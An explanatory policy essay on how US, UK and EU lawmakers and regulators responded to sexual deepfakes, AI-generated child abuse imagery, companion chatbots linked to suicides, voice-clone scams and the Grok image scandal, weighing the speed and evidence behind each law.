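In late 2017 a Reddit user calling himself "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which software had swapped in the faces of famous actresses. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported on them that December. From July 2019, Virginia's ban on sharing intimate images without consent also covered faked ones, and from January 2020 California let victims sue. Virginia's law had already been in force for two months when Deeptrace, a company that sold detection software, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96 percent of them pornographic.

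Congress took far longer to act. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on May 19, 2025 (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people, real or synthetic, without their consent. Platforms had another year to prepare, and since May 19, 2026, they have had to remove such an image and any identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (Inside Privacy, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*).

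The sponsors relied most on evidence from victims. Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate at her Texas school made fake nude pictures of her in October 2023. Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the bill, said Snapchat had left the pictures up for almost nine months, until his office intervened. The 48-hour limit is a direct response to his complaint about the delay, which a count of deepfakes could not have revealed.

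The act became law 19 months after Berry's case, about as long as Virginia's law took after the Motherboard article. Most of the 89 months had passed before Berry was harmed. There were many reports of deepfakes in those years, but the best-known victims were celebrities, and making a convincing fake took some skill. By 2023 a pupil could make one with an app. Congress may have responded to that change, or to witnesses whom its members found easier to identify with, and the dates are consistent with both explanations.

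### The UK offence on tools for making CSAM

In the UK, the decisive evidence came from a hotline, the IWF. The government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes two guides the IWF found in 2023. The first, found on dark-web forums in March, explained how to generate CSAM with a mainstream image model, and the second, found in May, explained how to train a model with existing abuse images. The images were already illegal, but models that offenders had adapted to produce them were not. One guide was enough to show legislators another gap, because a 2015 offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" excluded computer-made pictures.

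The government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill in February 2025, and it became law on April 29, 2026. The new offence covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies a program or service designed for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The bill took longer partly because of its size, as it also dealt with antisocial behaviour, protests and retail crime, according to Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*.

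After the law passed, the offence still needed a start date, which ministers in London choose for England and Wales and the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities choose for their own jurisdictions. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* marks the offence as "prospective", meaning not yet in force, though the website warns that its texts may not be fully up to date. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that a first group of the act's provisions took effect on June 29 and that some reforms on sexual offending were still to come. On October 15, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on separate offences covering "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude pictures.

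The factsheet also cites the rise in AI-generated abuse videos from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The IWF published that figure about 11 months after the bill was introduced, so it cannot have prompted the bill. A single web page the IWF had found, which linked to models adapted to imitate 128 named victims, was a better argument for an offence aimed at tools.

The IWF's counts give a rough measure of how much the recorded harm grew in the meantime. Its October 2023 study confirmed 2,562 realistic AI-generated images of child abuse:

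| By | Newly confirmed | Running total | Compared with October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2,562 | 2,562 | |
| End of 2024 | about 7,000 | about 9,600 | 3.7 times |
| End of 2025 | 8,029 | about 17,600 | 6.9 times |
| June 2026 | 6,310 still images | about 23,900 | 9.3 times |

The total therefore doubled about every ten months. It grew by about 7,000 in the roughly 14 months before the bill and by about 14,300 in the next 18 months, during most of which Parliament was considering the bill. The starting figure came from one month of posts on one forum, the last row leaves out videos, and later totals depend on where analysts searched. The new offence could not have prevented all these images, because some offenders use ordinary models and others already had adapted ones.

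### Companion chatbots and SB 243

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. About three months later, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill to regulate companion chatbots, which simulate a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Garcia campaigned for the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

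SB 243 requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell users that they are talking to software if they might think otherwise. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

Setzer's death may not have been the first of its kind. A Belgian newspaper reported in March 2023 that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot called Eliza. Counted from that report, the total lag is about 33 months instead of 22. The Belgian case received wide coverage but did not lead to a lawsuit in California. Garcia's complaint quoted the conversations at length and named a company, so legislators could see how the harm occurred and whom to regulate.

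The decision to introduce SB 243 did not rely on a count of cases. OpenAI published its estimate of suicidal planning among ChatGPT users two weeks after Newsom signed the bill. An earlier estimate might have affected how strict the law was. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He objected that it might amount to a total ban. The same few deaths were enough for him to accept warnings and procedures but not a broad restriction.

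### Scam bills and the duty to refund victims

Members of Congress proposed laws on AI-enabled scams before anyone had counted the scams. The Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act, introduced in September 2023 and again in 2025, would set up a task force to study how criminals use AI against banks and their customers. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act of November 2025 would increase penalties for fraud committed with AI. Its sponsors pointed to impersonations of Secretary of State Marco Rubio and of the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Senator Kelly was still urging Congress to act in July 2026, three months after the FBI's first count of AI-enabled scams and more than seven years after the first known voice-clone fraud.

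The UK responded to payment scams by requiring banks to refund victims rather than by regulating the technology scammers use. In September 2016 the consumer group Which? complained formally to regulators that banks seldom refunded customers whom criminals had tricked into sending money. The banks' trade body published a first count of such cases 14 months later. A voluntary code followed in 2019, Parliament passed a law in 2023, and since October 2024 banks have had to refund most victims up to £85,000. The rule applies whether or not the scammer used AI, so nobody has to establish whether a caller's voice was AI-generated.

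This is the clearest case in which something other than a lack of reporting caused the delay. Regulators had a well-argued complaint in 2016 and official-quality figures in 2017, but the duty took almost seven more years. The dispute was about who should pay, and better data did little to settle it.

None of the laws above seems to owe its passage to an AI incident collection. The pressure came from journalists and victims for the deepfake laws, from a hotline for the UK tool offence, from a bereaved mother's lawsuit for SB 243, and from a consumer group for the refund duty. Hotline figures can also mislead, as Pfefferkorn pointed out after a Senate bill's press release relied on the NCMEC total that Amazon's reports had inflated.

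### What regulators did with powers they already had

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Recipients, state officials and journalists made the calls public within a day. On February 8, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices counted as "artificial" under a 1991 law that generally forbids calls with artificial or recorded voices unless the recipient has agreed.

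The fastest statute in the table, Virginia's, took 19 months, more than 30 times as long as the FCC's 18 days. A harm that doubled every 3 months would grow by about 15 percent in 18 days and about 80-fold in 19 months. The comparison somewhat overstates the FCC's speed, because the agency had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023, and almost five years had passed since the first known voice-clone fraud.

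Regulators moved about as quickly over Grok in 2026. Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act 2023 on January 12, about two weeks after the surge in sexualised images began. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok temporarily. California's attorney general began an investigation on January 14, and the European Commission followed on January 26. X first restricted the image feature on January 9, before any of these investigations began. Official pressure and bad publicity may both have contributed to that decision, and nobody can separate their effects.

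Police also used existing criminal law to arrest several people for making CSAM with Grok, in some cases after X had reported them to NCMEC, according to *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (Masnick, 2026).

Standing powers have limits that these quick responses can obscure:

- An agency needs an old law whose wording fits the new harm. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the separate Grok app, because the 2023 act did not cover every chatbot.
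- Courts may reject the agency's reading. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court decided, in another case about the 1991 telephone law, that trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of it.
- Regulators cannot create crimes or new rights for victims. No reading of the 1978 law on images of children would have made it illegal to possess an adapted AI model in the UK.
- A ruling does little against people whom nobody can find. The FCC fined the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million, for falsifying the caller's number, but overseas scammers with cloned voices were already breaking the law.

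Agencies can also be slow. The FCC acted quickly because it only had to interpret a word, but the FTC took more than two years to make its rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies, which took effect in April 2024. In September 2026, the FTC was asking for comments on whether to extend the rule to advertising practices that may spread impersonation scams (Newsroom America, 2026).

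### Laws designed for incomplete evidence

A legislature can try to combine an agency's speed with a statute's authority by passing a law before it knows exactly how a harm will develop. One method is to delegate later decisions to ministers or a regulator. The Online Safety Act, for example, lets Ofcom update its codes of practice without another act. In November 2026, Ofcom used this power to require pornography sites to compare uploads with a database of known illegal material (DCMS, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material*, 2026). The IWF said its evidence had helped shape the codes. But Ofcom had first proposed the changes in mid-2025, so the process took over a year. Comparing uploads with known images also does not detect newly generated ones.

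Delegation can also delay a law after it passes, when ministers decide the start date. The House of Lords agreed in February 2025 to make it an offence to create intimate deepfakes of adults, and Parliament adopted the change that June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*. Ministers waited seven months, until the Grok scandal, to announce that the offence would take effect. A junior minister signed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) on January 15, and the offence took effect on February 6. If ministers had started it two months after the act passed, it would have covered the requests that UK users made to Grok over the New Year.

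The Crime and Policing Act requires chatbots such as Grok to protect users from illegal content, according to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026). The bill was already in progress when the scandal began, and it became law four months later. A new bill would have been very hard to pass that quickly.

Ministers can use delegated powers to permit things as well as forbid them. Under the act, the government can allow approved organisations to possess image generators in order to test them, so Parliament did not have to decide in advance which testers would need permission. Critics usually object that such powers let ministers make important choices with little debate, and that a later government may use them for purposes the original sponsors never intended.

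Laws can also schedule reviews. California's SB 53 requires a state department to advise every year, from January 2027, on whether the law still covers the right models and developers. An expiry date should, in theory, force lawmakers to act, which a review does not. But when the EU's temporary permission for companies to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material was due to end in August 2024, lawmakers had not agreed on a permanent law, so they extended the permission by 20 months.

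A third method ties duties to a threshold. The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which is why the Commission could itself open a case against X. The number of users measures exposure, and a company can supply it before anyone reports harm. A duty triggered by a certain number of reported incidents would be subject to every weakness of the reports. But size is a poor guide to some dangers, because a small site devoted to fake nude pictures may do more damage than a large one that seldom hosts them.

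### Overreach, weak targeting and takedown rules

Minnesota's ban on nudification technology shows that a law can target a real harm and still be badly drafted. xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the apps and Grok's use of the same technology, but argues that the ban is far too broad and violates the right to free speech. If a court agrees, Minnesota will have spent time on a law that doesn't protect anyone.

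The UK's offence on image generators applies to tools made or adapted to create abuse images, and the factsheet says it will not criminalise AI developers whose models offenders misuse. This narrow wording protects legitimate developers, but the offence gives them little reason to make their models safer. The IWF therefore wants compulsory safety tests before release. It cites its March 2026 survey, in which 78 percent of 2,204 UK adults agreed that companies should have to test for harm. The survey is evidence of political support for such tests but does not measure how much harm they would prevent.

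Takedown rules raise a different problem, because a platform must act before anyone has established the facts. Under the Take It Down Act, a person requesting removal must sign the request, identify the image, state a good-faith belief that it is nonconsensual and provide contact details, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). They do not have to prove the claim. Orrick notes that some of the platforms' duties remain unclear, including making reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

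The penalties give platforms a strong reason to remove posts before checking whether a request is justified. The FTC can seek up to $53,088 for each violation. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms, are you ready to take it down* advises companies that a single complaint can establish a violation if it shows that a valid request went unanswered and the image is still up. The act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, and has no specific penalty for a false request. If a post is worth $5 to a platform and leaving up an illegal image would certainly bring the maximum penalty, the platform would do better to remove the post whenever the chance that the request is justified exceeds about 1 in 10,000.

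In practice the FTC will not fine every mistake, which weakens the incentive to remove doubtful images. But critics fear that people will use the removal process against journalism, satire and lawful pornography, and President Trump heightened that fear in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the law himself. The UK's new act also sets a 48-hour limit and adds personal criminal liability for those who fail to comply, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. That may increase the pressure to remove doubtful images.

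The case for a short deadline is also strong, because a fake nude picture can spread through a school in an afternoon, while a wrongly removed post can be restored. A legislator could reduce the risk of abuse by penalising knowingly false requests and requiring platforms to publish how many requests they receive and reject, and how many removals they later reverse. The Take It Down Act does neither. Without those figures, nobody can tell how often its takedown rule suppresses lawful speech.

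### Whether the laws have reduced harm

The evidence is limited. When the FTC (2026) began enforcing the platform duties, it opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or have no removal process, and sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The complaints will reveal non-compliance only when victims know about an image, ask for its removal, wait 48 hours and then complain to the FTC. They will not show how many images people make.

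MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for pornographic deepfakes, closed in May 2025, about a week after Congress passed the Take It Down Act. Its operators blamed the loss of a service provider. The act may have influenced that provider, but the timing alone does not prove it.

In the UK, making, possessing or sharing a realistic synthetic image of child sexual abuse was already a crime when the Internet Watch Foundation found the first AI-generated examples in 2023, yet the number it confirmed kept growing. The ban may have slowed that growth but did not stop it. The offence covering AI models adapted to make such images is too new to assess.

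SB 243 will be hard to evaluate because companies changed their products before it took effect. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were giving far fewer unsatisfactory responses about suicide, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that November. Both companies were facing lawsuits from parents. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but a rise in that number could reflect more distress, more users or better detection.

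Only the UK's refund duty has produced useful early figures. The regulator reported that banks returned 88 percent of the eligible money in the first months. In the first half of 2025, there were fewer cases of the scams the duty covers than a year earlier, but losses were 12 percent higher. The duty moved much of the cost from victims to banks but has not clearly reduced fraud.

US states adopted their deepfake laws in different years, so researchers could in principle compare the states, as Romanosky and colleagues did for breach notification laws using years of complaints. A comparable record for sexual deepfakes would require a survey that started before the laws took effect, was repeated afterward, and was large enough to give reliable results for each state. Many states had passed their laws before Thorn's 2024 survey of young victims.
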